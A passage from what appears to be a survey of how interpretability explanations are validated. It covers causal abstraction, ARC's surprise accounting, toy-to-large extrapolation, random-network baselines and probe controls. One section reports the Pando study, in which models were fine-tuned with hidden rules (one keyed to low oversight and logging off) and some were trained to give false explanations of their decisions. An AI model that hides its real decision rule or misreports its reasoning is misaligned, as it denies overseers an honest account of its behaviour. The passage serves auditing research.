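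Such transformations might exist in theory but be impossible to find by training, so Sutter and colleagues trained some on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the task about Mary and John. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. Nonlinear transformations reached nearly perfect IIA on held-out prompts even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. Linear ones came close to perfect IIA in the 410-million-parameter model only once that model was fully trained.

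The choice of transformation also affected where in the network an algorithm appeared to be. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, linear transformations worked much less well in the third layer than in the first, while nonlinear ones worked almost perfectly in all three. One algorithm stayed near 50% with every transformation, though Sutter and colleagues suspect their transformations were too small to handle it.

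Restricting the search to linear transformations makes the test informative again, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they store some concepts nonlinearly. A perfect score under a linear transformation is still much better evidence than one under an unrestricted transformation, especially if the same procedure fails on a network with random weights.

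### Deriving accuracy from ten weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead judges an explanation by whether it leads to a good estimate of the network's performance, deduced from the weights rather than from test runs. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. In the family that ARC has studied most, the task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

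The smallest case ARC describes has ten weights and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC also built an ideal version by hand. After the first number, its two neurons hold

p = ReLU(x₀) and q = ReLU(−x₀)

After the second number, they hold

p′ = ReLU(x₁ − p + q) and q′ = ReLU(−x₁ + p − q)

The score for the first position is p′ − q′, and the score for the second is q′ − p′. With the numbers 5 and 3, the neurons first hold 5 and 0, then 0 and 2. The scores are −2 and 2, so the network correctly chooses the second position. Since p − q always equals x₀, the scores are always x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, so the ideal version never makes a mistake.

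The trained network does nearly the same thing. Each possible pair of numbers is a point in a plane, which ARC divides into six wedges. Within each wedge, the second score minus the first is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive. This difference should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. If the two numbers have opposite signs, it always has the right sign. If they have the same sign, the coefficients matter. In four wedges they differ, but in a direction that causes no errors. In the other two they have to be equal, and they are equal to within about one part in 2,048. Errors therefore occur only in a thin sliver of the plane. For normally distributed inputs, its share is about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000, which is close to the measured error rate. Estimating a rate this low by sampling would take tens of thousands of test runs.

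ARC judges whether this is a full explanation using surprise accounting, which counts in bits how many unexpected facts the explanation relies on. Checking the signs of the ten weights and the size of four of them adds 14 bits. Checking which coefficient is larger in four wedges adds 4, and the two near-equalities add about 11 each. Given these facts, the network's accuracy is no longer surprising and adds nothing, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no greater than the bits of optimisation used to select the network. ARC considers it plausible that the two numbers match here, but hasn't measured the optimisation.

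Surprise accounting penalises explanations that go through cases one by one. In a deep network the number of regions grows exponentially, so checking each one would soon need more bits than the weights contain. For a 32-parameter network with 98.5% accuracy, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, but is less sure of that.

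The network with 432 parameters reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found neurons that track the largest number so far, or the largest with one number left out, and used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other neurons are densely connected, and ARC couldn't match them to the handmade version. ARC challenged others to find a method that estimates the trained network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as random sampling does with the same compute.

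Nobody appears to have published a solution by early December 2026, although it is unclear how many people have tried. One early attempt closely described four of the 16 neurons with a formula based on the two largest numbers seen so far. But it came from observed activations, and the hard part is deriving the formula from the weights.

ARC's standard doesn't require an explanation to be unique. Running the XOR network on its four possible inputs would explain its accuracy in about four bits, without showing which neuron holds "A or B". The explanation also doesn't have to make sense to people. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, it could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, because an algorithm would use it. ARC avoids much of the problem that Méloux and colleagues found, but only by explaining why a network performs as it does instead of which algorithm it runs.

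### Rival accounts of permutation networks

Researchers have also disagreed about small networks without listing every possible explanation. One dispute concerns networks that learn to combine permutations, or rearrangements, of a set of objects. Each network receives two of the 120 permutations of five objects and has to name the permutation that results from applying one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks trained to combine permutations use representations, which assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and finds the permutation whose matrix matches the product.

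In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same architecture on the same task and found neurons that sort permutations into cosets, such as all those that send object 1 to position 5. Enough facts of this kind identify the answer. They found no matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. To test their account, they reversed the signs of the inputs' contributions to the neurons. Reversing one input's contribution reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to zero, but reversing both had no effect, as they had predicted.

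These interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results did little to confirm it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on a network for which the account couldn't be true, and the results pointed in the same direction.

Wu and colleagues found that each representation's matrices rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves, a structure both earlier groups had missed. This explains why neurons seem to follow both representations and cosets, and why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. A circuit needs a neuron for each ordered pair of vectors. The smallest set has five vectors for the first representation and ten for the second, so the first needs only 25 neurons and the second needs 100.

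Wu and colleagues then tested each account more strictly by turning it into a program for proving a minimum accuracy for a given network faster than by trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. Across 100 networks, the program based on their own account took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks, but gave no useful guarantee for about half, many of which turned out not to fit the account. The program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues warn that a failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation, because someone might write a better program for it.

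The earlier observations about individual neurons held in all the networks. The error was in inferring a complete algorithm from them, and even the improved algorithm covers only about half of the networks trained on one task.

### A test network with the wrong mechanism

Misreading a toy network does more damage if researchers use that network to test other methods. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, only a few of which are active at a time. The obvious solution is to give each neuron one input and ignore the other 50 inputs. Ignoring an active input between −1 and 1 gives an average squared error of 1/6, so the average over all 100 inputs is 1/12, or about 0.083.

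The trained network had a lower loss than this, so it seemed to perform computation in superposition. In this kind of computation, a network computes more functions than it has neurons by sharing neurons among inputs that are rarely active together. Braun and colleagues called what they saw "compressed computation" because they suspected that it might be something different. But they still treated the network's mechanisms as known when they used it to test their method of splitting a network's weights into parts.

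Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the lower loss to a side effect of the design. The network first writes its inputs along random directions that aren't quite at right angles, so they leak into one another. Bhagat and colleagues show that this is equivalent to training a simpler network on the target

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

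where the matrix M mixes the inputs. With sparse inputs and no M, the network did no better than the obvious solution. Up to a point, a larger M gave a lower loss. A network trained with M also lost its advantage as soon as training continued without it. The explanation isn't complete, because a solution built by hand from M alone didn't perform as well as the trained network.

A small change to the training produced the behaviour that the original network had only seemed to show. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the leak and used the fourth power of the error instead of the square, which penalises large errors more heavily. The network then computed all 100 functions about equally well, using a different combination of five to seven neurons for each input. When they moved one input's activations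 to another input's neurons, the strongest output was always the one for the second input. Given the combinations, a description with three numbers came within 13% of the trained network's loss, but the rest is only partly explained.

Heimersheim co-authored all three papers, so this is partly researchers correcting their own work. The original network's weights and task were fully known, but success on it didn't show that a method could find computation in superposition, because the network probably didn't contain any.

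### Do the explanations really conflict?

Having several perfect explanations matters less if they are equivalent. Makou and colleagues' interchangeable circuits in Pythia models support this view, as do the XOR formulas that differ only in their labels. But researchers can then make claims only about what the circuits share, not about the particular connections in any one of them. Researchers also have to test equivalence in each case, because *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in the analysis and finds circuits that are not functionally interchangeable.

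Explanations may also differ only in their level of description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that there must be more than one correct explanation, because each interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction. At the most detailed level, a circuit is a correct but useless explanation of itself. This argument fits the neuron that counts 1s and, to some extent, the permutation networks, where two partial accounts describe one structure. On this view, an exact score can pick out an explanation only after researchers have chosen a vocabulary. The argument doesn't resolve disagreements within one vocabulary, such as which neuron holds "A or B".

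Researchers can rule out some of the remaining candidates by also requiring linear mappings, proofs of accuracy, a stronger grade of minimality, or a causal reason for leaving out each component. In doing so they accept that a perfect score on the usual criteria isn't enough, and they have to justify each criterion they add. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity alone can determine which explanation is correct, since an explanation with one more neuron isn't obviously wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the model turns two minimal explanations into each other, so any criterion that respects the symmetry has to rate them equally.

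## When do findings in small systems hold in large models?

An exact score may identify the right answer in a small network, but researchers usually care about a larger one, so they need a reason to expect the result to transfer. For example, an SAE score that tracks planted features in synthetic data will track a language model's features only if the two systems share whatever properties make the score work. Checking this seems to require a list of the language model's features, and researchers who had that list wouldn't need the synthetic data.

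### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists have the same problem when they test chemicals on animals. The philosopher Daniel Steel named it the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by mould, which cause cancer in rats but not in mice. Nobody can ethically feed aflatoxins to people to find out which animal better predicts the effect in humans.

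Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the chain of steps in the animal, then compare the species only at the steps where a difference is likely and would change the result. For aflatoxins, one such step is metabolism. Its first phase is similar in mice, rats and humans, but the second phase detoxifies aflatoxins much more effectively in mice than in the other two. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation as rat cells. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was a better model than the mouse without following the whole process in a human body.

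Sometimes checking one late step is enough. If every effect of the poison has to pass through that step, and exposure still changes it in human cells, then no earlier difference between the species has blocked the effect. This supports the claim that the poison can cause cancer in humans, but not an estimate of how much cancer it causes.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that Steel's method works less well for predictions. Some people exposed to aflatoxins had already developed liver cancer, so there were human data to compare. But if nobody has handed out mosquito nets in a region, existing statistics can't show whether people there would sleep under them or fish with them.

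Interpretability researchers can intervene on any component of an existing language model, which puts them in a better position than Khosrowi's economists. If attribution patching works in a small model, they can patch a sample of edges in the large one and check whether the estimates still match the measured effects. The sample should include edges with low estimated effects, because saturation can give important edges low estimates. Patching a sample takes far less compute than patching every edge, so the small-model result remains useful. But this method doesn't help with SAE features, because researchers can't observe the true features, and it can't be applied to a model that nobody has trained yet.

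### Differences that change a measure

Reiss (2017) counts a difference between two systems as important if it concerns a feature that makes the causal relation hold, such as the digestive system in a claim about toxicity. At least four differences between toy systems and language models meet this standard, because experiments show that they affect how measures behave.

Feature statistics are the easiest part of a toy system to vary. Korznikov and colleagues' TopK SAEs recovered far fewer planted features when firing rates varied, and SCR's agreement with the ground truth changed between versions of the synthetic data. Nobody knows how often a language model's features fire, so researchers can't tell which version matches a real model.

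Large models and their training data also contain more redundancy. TRAK identified far fewer of the correct documents when Yu and colleagues used many documents per fact. Patching can miss a head's effect when backup heads compensate for it.

Networks trained on natural data differ from those that researchers build for tests. Edge attribution patching outperformed ACDC on most circuits that researchers had found by hand, but did worse than ACDC on circuits planted in networks. The local learning coefficient (LLC) estimator worked in linear networks but not in Ji and colleagues' tests on Pythia-1B.

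Finally, some errors can't be seen in a language model because its features are unknown. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the cross-layer transcoder, a method related to the SAE that researchers use to trace circuits across layers. In a toy model that computes Boolean functions, the transcoder replaced circuits of several steps with sums of one-step circuits that gave the same output. The experimenters could see this error only because they knew the real circuit.

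Researchers can correct for some differences but not for others. Suppose that attribution patching's error depends on the share W of attention heads that are saturated:

error = b + gW

Suppose the error in small models is b + gs, where s is the fraction of heads that are saturated, b = 0.05 and g = 0.4. A model with 10% of its heads saturated then has an error of 0.09, and one with 50% should have an error of 0.25. Researchers can count the saturated heads in a large model, but the prediction holds only if g is the same there. Khosrowi makes this point about economic forecasts, which often adjust for how common a factor is but assume that it works the same way everywhere. Researchers could check g in the large model by patching a sample of components, but they couldn't do the same for an SAE score because they have no true values to compare it with.

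### The same training data at different scales

The best evidence of transfer comes from models of different sizes trained on the same data. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on each of ten data distributions, such as Wikipedia or text picked by a data-selection method. They then measured each model's loss on six test sets.

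This gives a true correlation across scales, because each training distribution is a data point with two scores, one from a small model and one from the largest. The loss is also the quantity of interest at both scales, so a poor proxy in the large model can't explain a weak correlation.

Models with 57 million parameters, trained with 1/175 of the largest model's compute, generally gave much the same ranking of the distributions as the largest model. At 1/370 of the compute, the correlation stayed high on four test sets but broke down on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. Small models could be informative even on tasks they were bad at. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, some did no better than guessing, but their losses still rose and fell with those of the largest model.

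However, ten distributions is a small sample. A correlation of 0.9 across ten independent cases has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.98. The distributions also differ a lot from one another, which makes high correlations easier to get. Even if a small model's results correctly rank two very different sources, they may not correctly rank two similar mixtures.

How small a model can be also depends on what it is used for. Khaddaj and colleagues used influence estimates from small models to choose training data for the largest one, and the benefit began to shrink even when the small model had a quarter of the largest model's compute. The gap could be much larger for image classifiers. On ImageNet, estimates from networks 1,000 times smaller predicted the largest network's losses with an LDS of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for the largest network's own estimates. Using a small network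 therefore lost little accuracy, but both scores are low, and estimates that captured more of the effect of the data might depend more on scale.

None of these results concerns internal mechanisms. Two models can both improve when they train on Wikipedia and still use different circuits. To compare mechanisms, researchers first have to decide what counts as the same mechanism in two models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests five kinds of match: what a component does, where it is in the model, when it appears during training, how it connects to other components, and which region of weight space it occupies.

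Trott tested two of these, timing and position, on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine random seeds for each of four Pythia model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads emerged after about two billion tokens of training in all four sizes, and a single curve explained 95% of the variance in how strongly the leading head attended to the previous token. Their positions varied much more, even between seeds of the same size. A claim about when these heads form may therefore carry over to another Pythia model, but a claim about which layer they form in may not. The study measured only where the heads attended, not what effect they had.

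### Language models with a planted rule

Researchers can also train a known rule into an ordinary language model, which has the redundancy and natural training data that toy systems lack. For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input had ten fields describing something like a car or a user request, and each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of those fields. For example, a model might answer yes only if oversight was low, logging was off and the risk was above 70.

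Some models also learned to explain their answers truthfully, others learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and the rest learned no explanation. These differences matter because an interpretability tool can look useful even when asking the model would have worked as well.

To test a tool, Zhong and colleagues gave a second language model ten of the first model's decisions, along with the tool's output for the same ten inputs. It had to write down the rule, and a third model used that rule to predict further decisions. The average results were:

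| Information beyond the ten decisions | Accuracy, no explanation | Accuracy, true explanation | Accuracy, false explanation | Field score, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| SAE latents | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
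| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| None, but a program that searches decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 68.0% |

The field score is an F1 comparing the fields in the guessed rule with those in the real one. Only the gradient-based tools, RelP and plain gradients, reliably did better than no tool, and even their advantage in accuracy was small. A program that assumed only that the rule was a decision tree came within about three points of RelP without using the model's internals. RelP was clearly better at finding the right fields, so part of the difficulty was working out exact thresholds from ten examples.

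Zhong and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in each tool's scores was explained by whether a field belonged to the rule, beyond what the field's identity and value explained. The figure was 56% for RelP and at most about 2% for the SAE-based scores and for the logit lens, which reads intermediate activations as if they were the model's output. The logit lens mostly gave some fields higher scores than others regardless of the rule, which is method variance in the terms of the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

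Zhong and colleagues planted the rule that determines the model's output, so they know which fields and thresholds matter. They don't know how the model computes the output, and they don't claim that the model contains a decision tree. *Pando* can therefore show that a tool helps predict the model's decisions, but not that the tool has found the right circuit.

They argue that tools that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. That seems too strong for SAEs, because the published ones were trained on Gemma before it was fine-tuned and may lack features that the new rules added. An SAE might do better on a rule that a model learned during its original training.

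### Transformers with sparse weights

Another approach is to train a language model that is easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then pruned each model to the smallest set of nodes (neurons and similar units) that could still do a given task, fixing the rest at their average activations. Across 20 simple tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same overall loss.

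One circuit, which closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full sparse model made these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is limited evidence that the finding holds in dense models, because they could fail on long lists for another reason.

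Gao and colleagues also tried to link the two kinds of model by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second test on a different task had a weaker effect. The method is unlikely to scale to the most capable models, since sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense ones of similar ability.

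All the weights of a sparse model are visible, but nobody built a known correct circuit into it, so researchers still have to check the circuits that pruning finds. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced the small circuits in models trained on simple stories, but also showed that pruning could produce circuits for a task the model had never learned. In this nonsense task, the model had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit for it with about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

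Drori also tested whether circuits behave like the full model on new inputs. The model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by using the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that were almost always wrong. Drori replaced pruned activations with zeros because this gave smaller circuits than using averages, as Gao and colleagues did, but acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits. The results are evidence against the pruning method, not against training with sparse weights.

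A test of single weights shows how differently a measure can behave in sparse and dense models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark". To test the rule, they set the weight to zero everywhere, then restored it only where the rule applied. Recovery is the share of the lost performance that this brings back. They also restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should bring back little. The score is

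min(recovery, 1 − recovery where the rule does not apply)

A rule with values of 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.8, which is above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule also had to apply to at most half of the text, so that "always" couldn't pass. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | Reliably, on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
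| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, same architecture | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's sparse model passes 1.6 times as often as the dense one on the original text, but more than six times as often on new text. A researcher who had checked the original-text test only on sparse models would trust it far too much on Pythia, where almost all the apparent successes fail on new text. Some of the gap may come from noise, because single weights in dense models usually have smaller effects that are harder to measure. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim still found more interpretable weights in the sparse models when they compared weights with effects of similar size.

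### Carrying a tool from one model to another

Researchers can learn a translation between two models instead of assuming that the models are alike. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of language models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used the map to transfer tools from the first model to the second, including a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests.

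They tested 11 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, which form 110 ordered pairs. Recovery here means the share of the effect of the target model's own tool that the carried tool reproduces. It depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map:

| Tool | Ordinary questions | Ordinary questions plus prompts like the tool's | Mathematics problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | 54% | 102% | 2% |
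| Direction for correct answers, science questions | 16% | 88% | −66% |
| Direction for correct answers, common misconceptions | 77% | 98% | 15% |
| Sentiment classifier (accuracy; the target's own has 89.5%) | 81.7% | 89.6% | 57.5% |

The extra prompts had no labels from the target model. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests were enough on average, and size made little difference. A direction from a 1-billion-parameter model worked at 101% in a 70-billion-parameter model. Random directions had almost no effect on refusal, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the result.

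Armstrong and colleagues explain the pattern with a coverage score c between 0 and 1, which shows how much of the tool lies in directions along which the map's training data vary. If the two models' activations are linearly related on the relevant prompts, the angle θ between the carried tool (averaged over noise) and the target's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. In the best case, κ = 1, a coverage of 0.88 allows an angle of up to 28 degrees, and 0.995 allows less than 6. These were the average coverages for refusal before and after adding the extra prompts. Researchers can compute c without labels from the target, but c doesn't show which pairs of models will work best with a given map.

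The extrapolator's circle also applies to refusal. A direction built in the target from the same 32 requests recovered 97%, so transferring one from the other model saved almost no work. The transferred direction's success is still evidence that the two models represent refusal in corresponding ways. Transferring the direction for correct answers was more useful. On science questions, the transferred direction recovered 88%, while the best direction built in the target without labels did worse than using no tool.

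Armstrong and colleagues tested only single directions and simple classifiers, so it remains unknown whether SAE features or circuits carry over in the same way. The method also requires pairing the activations of two models on the same prompts. Synthetic activations don't come from prompts, so researchers can't use the method to connect a synthetic SAE test to a real model.

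## What besides a shared construct can make measures agree?

When researchers can't check a measure against exact values or carry a tool over from another model, they often rely on agreement between two measures in the large model. As the algebra of method variance showed, agreement between similar methods can be weak evidence about the construct. In neural networks, false agreement has four main sources. Both measures may change with a third variable, such as training time or model size. They may use the same data or the same kind of probe. They may depend on the same gradients. The geometry of the activations can also make unrelated measurements look similar.

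### A common trend

Suppose a researcher computes two scores, x and y, at many checkpoints of a training run, and each correlates at 0.8 with training time t. If the scores have nothing else in common, they correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which could easily pass for convergent validity. The partial correlation removes the part that comes from t:

r(x, y given t) = [r(x, y) − r(x, t) r(y, t)] / √[(1 − r(x, t)²)(1 − r(y, t)²)]

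Here the numerator is 0.64 − 0.64, so the partial correlation is zero. If the two scores had correlated at 0.75, the partial correlation would have been 0.11/0.36, or about 0.31.

The formula removes only a linear relationship with t. Many quantities change fastest early in training, so the logarithm of training time may be a better choice. The trend can also be hard to measure. Suppose both scores correlate with a model's general ability at 0.8, but researchers can control only for model size, which correlates with ability at 0.9. Each score then correlates with size at 0.72, and the partial correlation between the scores is 0.25 even though they share only ability.

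Controlling for a trend can also remove too much. If a circuit forms gradually during training, good measures of it will rise with training time, and the partial correlation will discard the change they detected. A partial correlation near zero therefore means the agreement adds no evidence beyond the trend, but the measures may still be good. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing models at the same training step, or by correlating changes between neighbouring checkpoints, as Ji and colleagues did with Pythia-1B.

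### Explanations of random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis picked out parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on noise produce about 500 false positives.

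*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which first appeared in December 2025, argues that interpretability has similar problems. It cites studies in which saliency maps, probes, SAEs and circuit searches gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In its own demonstration, a randomly initialised BERT, an early language model, processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in the model's activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

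Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but probes are harder to deal with. A random network still passes on information about the words in its input, and a word such as "awful" is strong evidence of a review's sentiment. The probe's success is therefore not due to chance, but it doesn't show that the network learned anything about sentiment.

The paper therefore compares the trained network with B random copies instead of with chance. The same method analyses all of them, and the p-value is

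p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If researchers test 12 layers and use the simplest correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by 12, they need at least 239 copies for any layer to pass.

Comparing the trained models with 100 random copies changed the conclusions of several probing experiments. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment better than chance, but no layer was clearly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were clearly better than the copies. The third test used Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and its random copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced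 this to about 38% by the end of the network, and the trained layers did better than the random ones.

These results show only that the probes' accuracy in the other BERT layers doesn't reveal what training added. Those layers may still contain information about grammar or sentiment. The answer also depends on which parts of the model researchers randomise. Randomising everything tests what the whole trained model contributes, while keeping the embeddings limits the test to the later layers.

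*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure errors. They would then report the uncertainty and test the explanation against alternatives, such as random networks, partly trained checkpoints or shuffled labels. One objection is that the failures come from particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper replies that many of the fixes so far, including random baselines, are themselves statistical.

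An explanation that beats a random network may still not be the only good one. If two components back each other up, several faithfulness scores could agree on a circuit that contains only one of them. Switching on the omitted component for an input that normally leaves both off would expose the mistake, because it would change the full network's output but not the circuit's. In a large network, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

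### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap et al. tested whether the usual scores for SAEs depend on what a language model has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens of text. They did the same for three random versions of each model: one with all its weights randomised, one that kept the trained embeddings, and one from before training began. In a noise control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token.

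They then scored 100 latents from each SAE with an automated interpretability measure, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The trained and random models had similar scores across sizes and layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the largest model, 16 sampled latents from the trained version scored between 0.63 and 0.99, while five from the earlier layers of the noise control scored between 0.46 and 0.57.

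A possible reply is that random networks preserve real structure in their input. Suppose an activation is a sparse sum of features, Dz, where D contains the features' directions and z their strengths. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse features in new directions. An SAE could then recover real features from a random network, and the explanations of those features could be accurate.

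Heap et al. raise this possibility, and their toy experiments support it. But they also found that a random network could make unstructured Gaussian noise easier to represent with a few latents, so the network may create some of the apparent structure. They don't settle which effect matters more in transformers.

Either way, the reply explains the high scores without making them evidence of learned computation. Latents from random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, such as the word "small", which made them easy to explain. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of them still had accurate explanations. Heap et al. could distinguish trained from random models by using the range of tokens and the explanation score together, but not by the average score alone. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.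 The random baselines in Korznikov et al. test something else, because they constrain the SAE and leave the language model trained.

### Shared probes

Researchers were already using controls for this kind of problem before SAEs became popular. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether probes find grammatical information in a model or learn the task themselves. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. For ELMo, another early language model, the results were:

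| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes agree almost perfectly on the real labels, but the more flexible one could have got most of its answers by memorising words. The control also reversed a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

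Random labels don't isolate the probe perfectly. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probing method reached 74% on random labels, which made it look unselective although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this to the model's activations, which can contain the information needed for the control task. Word identity, for example, is enough to look up a random label.

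A control therefore has to match the shortcut researchers are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. Patching worked more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe might succeed by detecting position alone. When the researchers shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, all 50 main probes beat their controls. The average margin was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

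### Shared gradients

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter to a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) gradually replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. Maps made from plain gradients changed, but those from a variant called guided backpropagation hardly did. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Two methods like guided backpropagation could therefore agree on the outline of a bird regardless of what the classifier had learned.

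Other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. If 80% of an image is black and black has the value zero, these methods all give those pixels a score of zero, whatever the gradient is. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a proof that two methods with quite different descriptions both reduce to the gradient times the input in ReLU networks with no bias terms and a baseline of zero. In that case, all three methods agree because they compute the same quantity.

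*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the choice of images and task confounds the test's results. When an image contains one object, highlighting that object may be reasonable for many different networks. When the paper used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a clearly different map for a random network.

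Two circuit discovery methods can also agree because they rely on the same gradients. If both use the gradient only at the original activation, both will miss a saturated attention head. Exact patching of even a small sample of heads is therefore a better check than a second gradient method.

### The geometry of activations

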